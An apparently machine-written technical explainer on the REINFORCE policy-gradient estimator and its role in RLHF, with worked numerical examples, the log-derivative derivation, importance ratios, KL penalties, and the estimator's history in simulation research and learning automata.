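# REINFORCE and the policy-gradient methods behind reinforcement learning from human feedback

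## Rewards, policies and learning from sampled actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores for its behaviour instead of examples of the right answer. In policy-gradient methods, one family of reinforcement learning algorithms, a neural network computes a probability for each available action. The algorithm samples an action from these probabilities, receives a score for it, and adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring actions more probable. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. A later one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

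### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, say 65°F. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward*, r, is a number received after each action. It is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy*, π_θ(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, where θ denotes the parameters (the adjustable weights) of the network that computes it. One policy might turn the heater on with probability 0.8 at 65°F and 0.1 at 73°F.

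Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat the computation of the reward as external to the learner, even when both are inside the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the learner must not be able to change it at will. The designer chooses what the reward measures. In the book's chess example, a program should earn reward only for winning, because one that earns reward for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and still lose the game.

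A *trajectory*, τ, is one complete run of states, actions and rewards. Its probability is a product:

p_θ(τ) = p(s_0) × π_θ(a_0 | s_0) × p(s_1 | s_0, a_0) × π_θ(a_1 | s_1) × …

The factors marked p describe the world, in this case how a room warms and cools. Only the factors marked π_θ contain the parameters.

The *return* from a given step is the total reward from that step to the end of the trajectory. Many applications discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that

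G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … = r_t + γ G_(t+1).

The second form makes the return easy to compute backwards. An exercise in Sutton and Barto has the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, with γ = 0.5. The return at the last step is 2, and the return at the step before it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Continuing backwards gives 8, then 6, then 2, which is the return for the whole run. Without discounting, the return for the whole run would be 12.

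Since both the policy and the world may be random, the same parameters produce a different return each time. Training therefore aims at the *expected reward*, J(θ), which is the average return over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability. The tool for raising it is *gradient ascent*. The gradient ∇J(θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which J rises as that parameter increases. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

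θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a policy with one parameter, θ, turns the heater on with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the reward is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Expected reward then equals p. At θ = 0 it is 0.5, and its derivative, p(1 − p), is 0.25. A gradient step with α = 1 moves θ to 0.25 and raises expected reward to about 0.56, and a second step raises it to about 0.62. This calculation is easy only because the rewards of both actions are known beforehand, whereas a system that learns by trial receives only the reward for the action it took.

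### Why backpropagation does not suffice

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation. A formula measures the error between the network's output and the correct answer. Every operation between the parameters and the error has a known derivative, and backpropagation uses the chain rule to multiply these derivatives, working back from the error to each parameter.

Reward breaks this chain in two places. It usually reaches the network as a number from outside, such as a game score or a person's rating, so there is no formula to differentiate. A random draw also stands between the network and the reward. Suppose the network gives "on" a probability of p = 0.7. The program generates a random number u between 0 and 1 and turns the heater on if u is below p. If u is 0.42, the heater goes on, as it would have at p = 0.699 or p = 0.701. A tiny change in the parameters doesn't change the action,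 so the derivatives of the action and the reward are both zero. (Exactly at p = u the action jumps, and no derivative exists.) But if the reward is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the expected reward equals p, and its derivative with respect to p is 1. Differentiating through a single run gives 0 instead of the correct 1. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) explicitly adopts the convention that the gradient of any sampling operation is zero.

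In RLHF the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons. Although this network is differentiable, backpropagation can't carry the derivative of the score back to the policy, because the reward model's input is a series of sampled tokens (words or pieces of words), and one can't differentiate through the sampling step.

When a random variable is continuous, a program can often differentiate through the sampling step by rewriting the variable as a smooth function of the parameters and some fixed noise. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) extends this to discrete choices by replacing each one with a continuous approximation. This requires a reward that is defined and differentiable for blends of several choices, but a human rater cannot score a reply whose third word is a blend of 70 per cent "yes" and 30 per cent "no".

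*Backprop-Q* (2018) points out that REINFORCE needs only the value of the reward function, not its derivative, and that it handles both discrete and continuous variables. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that its parameter changes follow the gradient of expected reward on average. Individual gradient estimates are noisy because each depends on which actions were sampled.

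### Learning values or adjusting the policy

Another group of methods learns values first. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, the best known of these methods, estimates the return from each action, assuming the system takes the best action at every later step. The system then picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally tries a random one.

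In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues described estimating values and deriving a policy from them as the standard approach. They wrote that it had so far proved too difficult to analyze theoretically when the values came from an approximation, such as a neural network, instead of an exact table. They gave the policy its own parameters and adjusted them along the gradient of expected reward.

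Adjusting the policy directly also has practical advantages, several of which Sutton and Barto list. The policy can learn specific probabilities for its actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which a rule of always taking the highest-valued move cannot express. A policy can also handle continuous actions easily. To control a motor, the network can output the mean and spread of a normal distribution and draw the torque from it, whereas a value method would have to search a continuous range for the best torque.

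### A language model as a policy

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, and it writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. These probabilities are already a policy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes, so training can adjust the model's existing weights and needs no separate policy network. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 128,000. Adding that token to the end of the text gives the new state.

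Within the same framework, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) assigns a reward of zero to every token except the special token that ends the reply, which receives the score of the whole reply. Rewards are normally not discounted (γ = 1). Lambert argues that weighting tokens by their position would be arbitrary because the score applies to the complete reply, though he expects that discounting may return for models that act in many separate steps, such as tool calls and web browsing.

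One can also treat the whole reply as a single action. The prompt is then the only state, and the trajectory ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025) defines this response-level view beside the token-level one, and a simple identity connects them. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) × π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) × π_θ(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

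A three-token reply whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09, the product of the three. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum over tokens. So if every token receives the reward of the full reply, treating the reply as one action leads to the same update as treating each token as an action. The updates differ when an algorithm scores tokens separately, as PPO usually does using a second network that predicts returns.

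### Estimates from samples: bias and variance

Nobody can compute a language model's expected reward exactly, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 possible replies of 100 tokens. A training program instead estimates it by drawing some prompts from a dataset, generating replies and averaging their rewards.

The replies have to be sampled from the current policy (*on-policy* sampling), because J(θ) is an average under that policy's probabilities. Each update changes the policy, so strictly on-policy training needs new replies for every update. Lambert notes that this slows training substantially, and that recent work with language models tends to be slightly off-policy, using replies from a somewhat older version of the model.

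Bias and variance measure how good such an estimate is. The *bias* is the average the estimate would have over many repetitions, minus the true value. The *variance* is the average squared distance of single estimates from that average. Suppose each reply earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the true expected reward is 0.5. An estimate from one reply is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has no bias and a variance of 0.25. Averaging n independent replies divides the variance by n. Always answering 0.4, without sampling, gives a variance of zero and a bias of −0.1. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so the fixed answer has an error of 0.01, the same as an average over 25 replies. An average over fewer replies has a larger error than the fixed answer, but its error falls below 0.01 with more than 25 replies, while the fixed answer's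 error stays the same however much data there is.

Gradient estimates have bias and variance in the same sense, one parameter at a time. High variance is a persistent problem for policy-gradient methods, and Lambert notes that variance is higher where rewards are sparse. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, 85 per cent of batches of 16 replies contain no success. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the plain REINFORCE update from such a batch is zero. According to Sutton and Barto, subtracting a state's value from the return reduces variance without adding bias, while replacing part of the return with a learned prediction often reduces variance substantially but introduces some bias.

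### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The thermostat in Lambert's example starts from a random policy, but RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluent text, and careless training can ruin it. Engineers therefore need a measure of how far the new policy has drifted from the old one. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

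D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose Q gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and P gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of P from Q is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

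In RLHF, P is normally the model being trained and Q is a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This order heavily penalises the new model for favouring text that the reference model would hardly ever write. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.001, the new model raises it to 0.5, and one other token has the remaining probability in both cases. The divergence is then about 2.8, whereas the opposite order would give only about 0.7. For whole replies, the sum over outcomes is again far too long to compute, so training programs estimate it by sampling replies from the new model and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

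Between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained reward models on people's preferences between model outputs and used PPO to raise a language model's expected score. They did this first for tasks such as summarising text and later, with OpenAI's InstructGPT, for following instructions in general. PPO is more complex than REINFORCE, but it is built on the same method of estimating the gradient of expected reward from only sampled actions and their rewards.

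## The REINFORCE estimator and why it works

The REINFORCE estimator is the reward of a sampled action multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of that action's probability. On average, it equals the gradient of expected reward. We can see why with a model that has only two possible replies.

Suppose the model writes reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2. A earns a reward of 11 and B a reward of 10. One parameter θ sets the probability of A through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ is log 4, or about 1.39. Expected reward is 11p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.16. A training program that receives one reply and its reward at a time has to produce estimates of this derivative that average 0.16, without knowing both rewards beforehand.

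### From a sum to an average

Expected reward is a sum over actions:

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a).

Only the probabilities depend on θ, so differentiating gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_a r(a) ∇π_θ(a).

In the example, the probability of A rises at a rate of 0.16 as θ increases, and the probability of B falls at the same rate. The sum is 11 × 0.16 − 10 × 0.16 = 0.16, which is the correct gradient. This sum counts each reply once, but sampling produces A four times as often as B. A program that averaged r(a) ∇π_θ(a) over sampled replies would therefore get 0.8 × 1.76 + 0.2 × (−1.6), or about 1.09, nearly seven times too much.

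Multiplying and dividing each term by π_θ(a) corrects for this:

∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) × r(a) × ∇π_θ(a) / π_θ(a).

The leading π_θ(a) makes the sum an expectation under the policy. The fraction at the end is the derivative of a logarithm, since ∇log f = ∇f / f for any positive function f. Therefore

∇J(θ) = E[ r(a) ∇log π_θ(a) ], with a sampled from π_θ.

The gradient ∇log π_θ(a), called the *score* of the action, measures the relative change in the action's probability. A rare action therefore has a large score, which makes up for how seldom it appears. The score of A is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2 and the score of B is −0.16 / 0.2 = −0.8. When the model writes A, the estimate is 11 × 0.2 = 2.2. When it writes B, the estimate is 10 × (−0.8) = −8. Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, and the one from B has the wrong sign, but their probability-weighted average is the true gradient, 0.8 × 2.2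 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0.16.

### What the derivation assumes

The policy must be differentiable in its parameters, which holds for the usual neural networks. When actions are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and the derivation must also swap the order of differentiation and integration. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such estimators, gives an example where the swap fails. The action is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, and the reward is the number itself. The average reward is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2. The probability density is 1/θ throughout the range, so the score is −1/θ and the estimator averages −1/2, which has the wrong sign. The error arises because raising θ makes higher numbers possible, and samples from the old range provide no information about them. Language models avoid this problem because their output layer gives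 every token a positive probability whatever the parameters are.

The samples must also come from the current policy. Suppose they came from an older version of the model that wrote A and B equally often. The average estimate would be 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × (−8) = −2.9, and training would push the model towards the worse reply. We can correct the estimate by weighting each reply by its *importance ratio*, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the weighted average is again 0.16.

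In practice, even freshly generated replies violate this assumption slightly. Training systems typically use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two can compute different token probabilities from the same parameters (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model and found that, with fresh replies, the basic policy gradient was most stable when it included an importance-ratio correction for this mismatch.

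Finally, the reward must depend on the parameters only through the action. Otherwise the product rule adds a second term, the average of ∇r. A frozen reward model meets this condition, but RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, and the penalty for a sampled reply, β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), contains the policy. The usual practice, described by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, is to compute the penalty once when the model generates the reply and then treat it as a constant. This doesn't change the plain on-policy gradient, because the omitted term is −β times the average score, and scores average to zero under the policy that produced the samples (in the example, 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0).

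### Williams's rule and Theorem 1

Williams wrote the rule for a network of units that each produce a random output. After every trial, the network sends the same reward r to all units, and each weight w_ij changes by

Δw_ij = α_ij (r − b_ij) e_ij.

Here α_ij is a learning rate, b_ij is a baseline, and e_ij is the derivative of the log-probability of the unit's output with respect to the weight. This derivative is the score, which Williams called the *characteristic eligibility*. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which is the formula in words. The baseline must not depend on the output being evaluated, so that it leaves the average update unchanged. Setting it to zero gives the estimator derived above.

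For a unit that outputs 1 with logistic probability p and 0 otherwise, the eligibility is (y − p)x, where y is the output and x is the input. If x = 1, p = 0.8, and y = 1 stands for reply A, the score is 0.2 for reply A and −0.8 for the other reply.

Williams's Theorem 1 relates the average update to the gradient of expected reward J. The average change in each weight is its learning rate, α_ij, times the corresponding partial derivative of J. If all weights have the same learning rate α, the average update is therefore α times the gradient. If the learning rates differ, the average update may point in another direction, but its inner product with the gradient is never negative, because it is a sum of squared partial derivatives, each multiplied by a non-negative learning rate. When every learning rate is positive, the inner product is zero only where the gradient is zero, so anywhere else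 a small enough step along the average update raises expected reward.

Modern networks confine the randomness to the output, a case Williams also covered. The hidden units are all deterministic, so the log-probability of a given output is a differentiable function of every weight. Backpropagation can therefore compute its gradient, the score, and the reward only multiplies the result.

Theorem 1 describes the average update, so a single run of training can still go wrong. In the two-reply example both rewards are positive, so each update raises the probability of whichever reply the model has just written. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first three replies are all B in about 3.7 per cent of runs, and the probability of A then falls from 0.8 to 0.37. Williams showed that the effects of such bad luck can be permanent, using an older learning rule for two actions that is a special case of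 REINFORCE. That rule always ends up choosing a single action, which can be the worse one, even though the average update is always towards the better one. Williams had no general convergence theorem for REINFORCE and relied on simulations to study its long-run behaviour.

### Episodes and Theorem 2

Many tasks provide a reward only after a series of actions. For an episode of several steps with one reward at the end, Williams's rule becomes

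Δw_ij = α_ij (r − b_ij) Σ_t e_ij(t).

The program adds up the scores from all steps and multiplies the sum by the final reward. Theorem 2 extends the guarantees of Theorem 1 to this rule. To prove it, Williams imagined a separate copy of the network for each time step, with the same weights in every copy. Theorem 1 applies to each copy, and the derivative with respect to a shared weight is the sum of the derivatives with respect to its copy in each network.

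The log-derivative argument leads to the same rule. The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy factors and world factors, and its logarithm is a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log p(s_0) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ_t log p(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t).

The terms for the starting state and the world's responses don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero and only the scores of the actions remain. A thermostat can therefore learn by REINFORCE without a formula for how the room warms and cools.

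The rule needs only one running total per parameter, which the program can update during the episode, before it knows the reward. But the rule gives every action in the episode the same credit or blame, including actions that had no effect on the outcome. Williams reported that episodic REINFORCE learned especially slowly in simulations and attributed this to the uniform credit.

### Tokens and whole replies

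For a language model, the sum over steps confirms that the token-level and response-level views give the same plain gradient estimate when the only reward comes at the end:

r ∇log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t r ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each time choosing "yes" with probability p = 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, where p is the logistic function of a single parameter θ. The reply "yes no" has token scores of 0.2 and −0.8, which add up to −0.6. Treated as a single action, the reply has probability p(1 − p), and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − 2p, which is also −0.6. With a reward of 5, the update is −3 whether the reply is treated as two actions or one.

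The token sum is also convenient to calculate. The network generates a reply one token at a time, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished reply in a single pass.

The two views lead to different estimators when the replies come from a different policy and the program applies importance ratios. The ratio for a whole reply is the product of its token ratios. If each of 100 tokens is 1 per cent more probable under the current policy, each token's ratio is 1.01, but the reply's ratio is 1.01^100, or about 2.7. Weighting by the whole-reply ratio keeps the estimate of ∇J unbiased, but in long replies the product can span several orders of magnitude, so a few samples dominate the average. Weighting each token by its own ratio gives a steadier estimate, but of the gradient of a different objective. Zheng and colleagues showed that this objective is a first-order approximation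 to expected reward. When the token ratios are 1 + δ_t with small δ_t, their product is roughly 1 + Σδ_t. In the 100-token case, the approximation gives 2 instead of 2.7. With token ratios of 1.001, it gives 1.1, and the exact product is 1.105.

### How REINFORCE differs from supervised learning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of replies from a dataset, often written by people. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the supervised gradient with the policy gradient. Both are averages of ∇log π_θ(y | x), but the policy gradient multiplies each of these gradients by a reward and uses replies sampled from the model being trained. If correct replies earn 1 and all others 0, a REINFORCE update is identical to a supervised step on the correct replies the model has just written.

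The methods diverge if training continues on the same replies. Suppose a program collects a large set of replies from the two-reply model, 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B, and maximises their log-probability weighted by reward. The gradient is

0.8 × 11 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 10 × p.

At p = 0.8 this is 0.16, the same as the policy gradient. But it reaches zero at p = 8.8 / 10.8, or about 0.815, and training stops there even though the true gradient of expected reward is still 0.15. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that weighted training on fixed data teaches the model to imitate the old distribution reweighted by reward. To go further, the program has to draw new replies from the updated model. Each complete round of collecting and fitting multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.1, from 4 to 4.4 to 4.84, so the probability of A approaches 1 only if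 the rounds continue.

For non-negative rewards, the reward-weighted log-likelihood is, up to a constant, a lower bound on expected reward. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) derives this bound from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the importance ratio. The two sides are equal only at u = 1, so the bound is exact when the current policy is the one that generated the data. Raising the bound from that point also raises expected reward, but the bound loosens as the current policy moves away from the one that generated the data.

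Negative rewards make old data risky to train on. If a fixed dataset contains a reply with a reward of −1, the objective includes −log π_θ(y | x), which grows without limit as the reply's probability approaches zero. Training can keep lowering that probability indefinitely and damage the rest of the model in the process. On-policy sampling prevents this because the model rarely generates a reply that has become improbable, so training rarely lowers its probability further. When Le Roux and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, REINFORCE without a correction for old data lost substantial accuracy as the policy moved away from the one that had generated the replies. Their method multiplies the update from each negative reply by its importance ratio, capped at 1, so the update shrinks as the reply becomes less probable.

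Researchers disagree about whether such training should be called reinforcement learning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO, a descendant of REINFORCE popular for training language models, reduces to a form of filtered, iterative supervised fine-tuning when rewards are binary and every token receives equal credit. The algebra holds under the paper's simplifications, which include dropping the KL penalty. But the equivalence requires the fine-tuning to be iterative, because each GRPO update changes the distribution that supplies the next batch, whereas supervised learning on a fixed dataset has a fixed target.

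### Finite differences

The most direct way to measure a gradient is to change a parameter slightly and see whether the average reward rises. Raising θ by 0.1 in the two-reply example increases expected reward by only 0.0155. The rewards of individual replies vary by much more, so a program would need about 1,300 replies at each value of θ just to reduce the noise to the size of that increase. It would also have to repeat the test for each of a language model's billions of parameters.

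REINFORCE gets the same information from one set of samples. The survey of gradient estimators shows that the score is the limit of a reweighted finite difference. If θ rises by 0.1, A becomes 1.0194 times as probable and B 0.9224 times as probable. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.194 and −0.776, and as the change in θ shrinks, these numbers approach the scores 0.2 and −0.8. The program has the policy's formula, so it can calculate how a change in any parameter would alter the probability of the reply it already has, without running the altered policy.

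### Differentiating through the noise

Williams also showed how to separate the noise from the parameters when the action is continuous. A unit that draws its output from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ can compute

y = μ + σz,

where z comes from a standard normal distribution that doesn't depend on the parameters. For a fixed z, the derivative of y is 1 with respect to μ and z with respect to σ, so backpropagation can pass through the random draw. Machine-learning researchers took up this idea widely in 2014, and it is now best known as the *reparameterisation trick*. The general name is the *pathwise gradient*.

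Pathwise gradients use the slope of the reward as well as its value, which often makes them much less noisy. With μ = 1, σ = 1 and a reward of −(y − 3)², the true gradient with respect to μ is 4. The pathwise estimate, −2(y − 3), has a variance of 4, while the REINFORCE estimate, −(y − 3)²(y − 1), has a variance of 87. However, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* compares the methods on several simple functions and finds that the pathwise estimate can be noisier when the function changes sharply.

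The method does not work for discrete actions. Williams noted that for a unit whose output is 0 or 1, the average derivative of the reward with respect to the output may have no particular relationship to the gradient of expected reward. For example, let y be 1 with probability p = 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be y². Expected reward is p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1. The derivative of y² is 2y, which averages 1.6. Writing the reward as y instead gives the same reward for both outputs, but the average derivative becomes 1. The averages differ because the derivative depends on the reward formula at values of y between 0 and 1, which the unit never outputs.

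Separating the noise from the parameters doesn't help either. A program can sample a token by adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's logit (its unnormalised log-probability) and choosing the token with the largest total. The choice is then a function of the parameters and separate noise, but, as *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) explains, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as it was for the thermostat's random draw.

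The continuous approximation from *The Concrete Distribution*, also called Gumbel-softmax, blends the tokens instead. Unlike a human rater, a reward model can score a blend of token vectors and return a gradient, but that gradient is for an input the language model would never write. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) measures the approximation error as the distance between the blend and the actual token's vector. Lowering the temperature, τ, brings the blend closer to a single token but makes the gradient noisier. *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026) traces the noise to rare switches between choices, which occur with probability proportional to τ and produce gradients proportional to 1/τ. The average gradient stays finite, but the average squared gradient grows like 1/τ, so the variance grows without bound as the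 blend approaches a real token.

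## Where REINFORCE came from

The estimator behind REINFORCE had been in print since the late 1960s in the study of computer simulations, though many accounts call REINFORCE the first policy-gradient method. Williams came to the estimator from research on learning, and his 1992 paper cites none of the simulation work.

### The score-function method in simulation

Engineers simulate a factory or a computer network by drawing random arrival and service times and measuring a result, such as the average waiting time. They often want to know how the result would change if they altered a setting. The traditional approach is to run the simulation again at several different settings. The *score-function method* estimates the gradient from a single run:

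∇ℓ(v) = E[ L(Y) ∇log f(Y, v) ].

Here v stands for the settings, Y for the random inputs, f for their probability density, L for the measured result and ℓ for its average. Replacing L with the reward and f with the policy gives the REINFORCE estimator without a baseline.

Kleijnen and Rubinstein (1996), in *Optimization and Sensitivity Analysis of Computer Simulation Models by the Score Function*, list four independent introductions of the score-function method: Mikhailov in 1967; Miller in 1967; Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva in 1968; and Rubinstein in 1969. Glynn rediscovered it in 1986, as did Reiman and Weiss, and it also became known as the *likelihood-ratio method*. Reinforcement learning researchers now count the 1968 paper among the earliest work related to policy gradients.

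*Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* (Glynn, 1990) describes one application. A computer's processor sends a fraction θ of its jobs to one input/output device and the rest to another device with a different speed. The designer wants the θ that minimises the average time a job spends in the system. If the simulation routes each job at random, the score of a decision is 1/θ for a job sent to the first device and −1/(1 − θ) for a job sent to the second. Suppose θ = 0.6 and a short run sends 7 of 10 jobs to the first device. The scores add up to 7/0.6 − 3/0.4, or about 4.2. If the jobs took 5 seconds on average, the run's estimate of the gradient is 5 × 4.2, or about 21. The average over many such runs approaches the true gradient, so the designer doesn't need a formula for how the queues build up.

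In an earlier overview, Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, fed such estimates into the Robbins–Monro algorithm, a standard method for optimising with noisy measurements:

θ_(n+1) = θ_n − (a/n) V_(n+1),

where V is the latest gradient estimate and a is a positive constant. The sign is negative because the aim is to reduce a cost. The steps shrink as n grows, so the noise averages out, and under suitable conditions θ approaches the best setting with an error proportional to 1/√n.

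Glynn showed that when the goal is a long-run average, the variance of the basic estimate grows in proportion to the length of the run. In the routing example, the variance of the summed score is N/(θ(1 − θ)) for N jobs, or about 42 for 10 jobs and 4,200 for 1,000 jobs, while the average time per job approaches a constant. Many queueing systems start afresh whenever they empty, so one remedy is to cut the run at those moments into short independent cycles, each with a short sum of scores. Episodic REINFORCE has the same problem with long episodes because it also multiplies a sum of scores by a single result.

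Simulation researchers also used importance ratios to answer "what if" questions. Kleijnen and Rubinstein simulated 10,000 customers in a queue whose server was busy 80 per cent of the time, and used this one run to estimate the average waiting time at loads between 20 and 80 per cent. The estimates were reasonable at loads of 40 per cent and above, but their variance grew sharply at lower loads, which were further from the one simulated.

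### Learning automata

The other line began in mathematical psychology, with models of how people and animals learn. *Learning Automata* (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974) illustrates the problem with a student who repeatedly chooses one of several answers to a question. The teacher replies "right" or "wrong" but is unreliable, so any answer can receive either reply. The correct answer is the one least likely to be called wrong. A *stochastic learning automaton* takes the student's place. It stores a probability for each answer, picks an answer at random according to those probabilities, and adjusts them after the reply.

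Under the *linear reward-inaction* rule, a reward for action i changes the probabilities to

p_i ← p_i + a(1 − p_i), and p_j ← p_j − a p_j for every other action j,

where a is a step size between 0 and 1. After a penalty, nothing changes. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the step size is 0.1, and the second action earns a reward. The new probabilities are 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Psychologists considered this rule first, and Shapiro and Narendra later devised it independently for engineering.

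Reward-inaction can settle on a worse action, although researchers at first reported that it always finds the best one. They argued that the average probability of the best action keeps rising and cannot exceed 1, so it must approach 1. Narendra and Thathachar pointed out that this does not follow, because a rising average can level off below 1. In any single run, the probability of the best action ends at either 0 or 1, so the average over runs approaches the share of runs that end at 1. If that share is 95 per cent, the average levels off at 0.95, and the other 5 per cent of runs end on a worse action. Reducing the step size can bring the share as close to 100 per cent as desired, but it slows learning.

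### Reward-inaction as a REINFORCE algorithm

Williams showed by substitution that the two-action version of reward-inaction is a REINFORCE algorithm. Let y be 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and let the adjustable parameter be p, the probability of the first action. The log-probability of the chosen action is log p if y = 1 and log(1 − p) if y = 0. Its derivative with respect to p, the score, is therefore 1/p or −1/(1 − p), just as in Glynn's routing problem. A single formula covers both cases:

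e = (y − p) / (p(1 − p)).

In Williams's rule, set the baseline to zero and the learning rate to αp(1 − p). Williams's definition permits this rate because it depends on the parameter but not on the action drawn. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving

Δp = α r (y − p).

If the first action earns a reward of 1, p rises by α(1 − p). If the second action earns it, p falls by αp. If the reward is 0, p stays the same. These are the reward-inaction updates with a = α.

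Theorem 1 therefore applies to the automaton. If the two actions earn rewards with probabilities d_1 and d_0, the average change in p is αp(1 − p)(d_1 − d_0), which always favours the better action. Narendra and Thathachar's warning also applies to REINFORCE.

### From automata to networks

A basic automaton has no input and can learn only one best action. Barto, Sutton and Brouwer removed this limit in 1981 with the *Associative Search Network*, which learned a separate response to each input pattern. An ordinary associative memory needs a teacher to provide the correct output for each input, but this network searched for the output with the highest payoff. Its units added random noise to a weighted sum of their inputs and switched on if the total was positive. Williams later observed that such a unit is equivalent to one that switches on with a probability determined by the weighted sum.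 REINFORCE applies to these units if the noise has a smooth distribution.

Barto and Anandan (1985) then combined learning automata with supervised pattern classification in the *associative reward-penalty* rule. For a logistic unit and a reward between 0 and 1, the rule is

Δw = α[ r(y − p) + λ(1 − r)(1 − y − p) ]x,

where x is the input and λ lies between 0 and 1. The first term makes a rewarded output more probable. The second makes the opposite output more probable after a failure, usually by a smaller amount. With λ = 0 only the first term remains, and the rule is REINFORCE with a baseline of zero.

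With a positive λ, the average update no longer follows the exact gradient, but the unit is kept from always choosing an action that sometimes fails. Suppose one action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, with λ = 0.1. The average update is zero when the probability of choosing the better action is about 0.976, so the unit still tries the other action about 2 per cent of the time. Barto and Anandan proved a form of optimal performance for the rule in the case of a single unit whose input patterns are linearly independent.

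### Williams and backpropagation

Ronald Williams (1945–2024) trained as a mathematician and from 1983 to 1986 worked in David Rumelhart's research group at the University of California, San Diego. With Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton he wrote the 1986 paper that made backpropagation widely known. That year he also issued a technical report on reinforcement learning in neural networks. More reports and conference papers followed in 1987 and 1988, after he moved to Northeastern University in Boston. Many of the results in the 1992 paper come from these earlier publications, so the usual date for REINFORCE is several years too late. Jay Aslam, a colleague at Northeastern, recalls in Khoury College of Computer Sciences' *Ron Williams* that he was quiet and humble and wrote relatively few papers, but that they were hugely influential.

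Joining REINFORCE to backpropagation mattered because networks made entirely of random units learn inefficiently, since noise from all the other units obscures each unit's effect on the reward. Suppose 101 units each output 1 with probability 0.5, and the reward is the number of ones. Even after subtracting the average reward, the gradient estimate for one unit has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Averaging about 100 trials reduces the standard deviation to the size of the mean, and the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of units.

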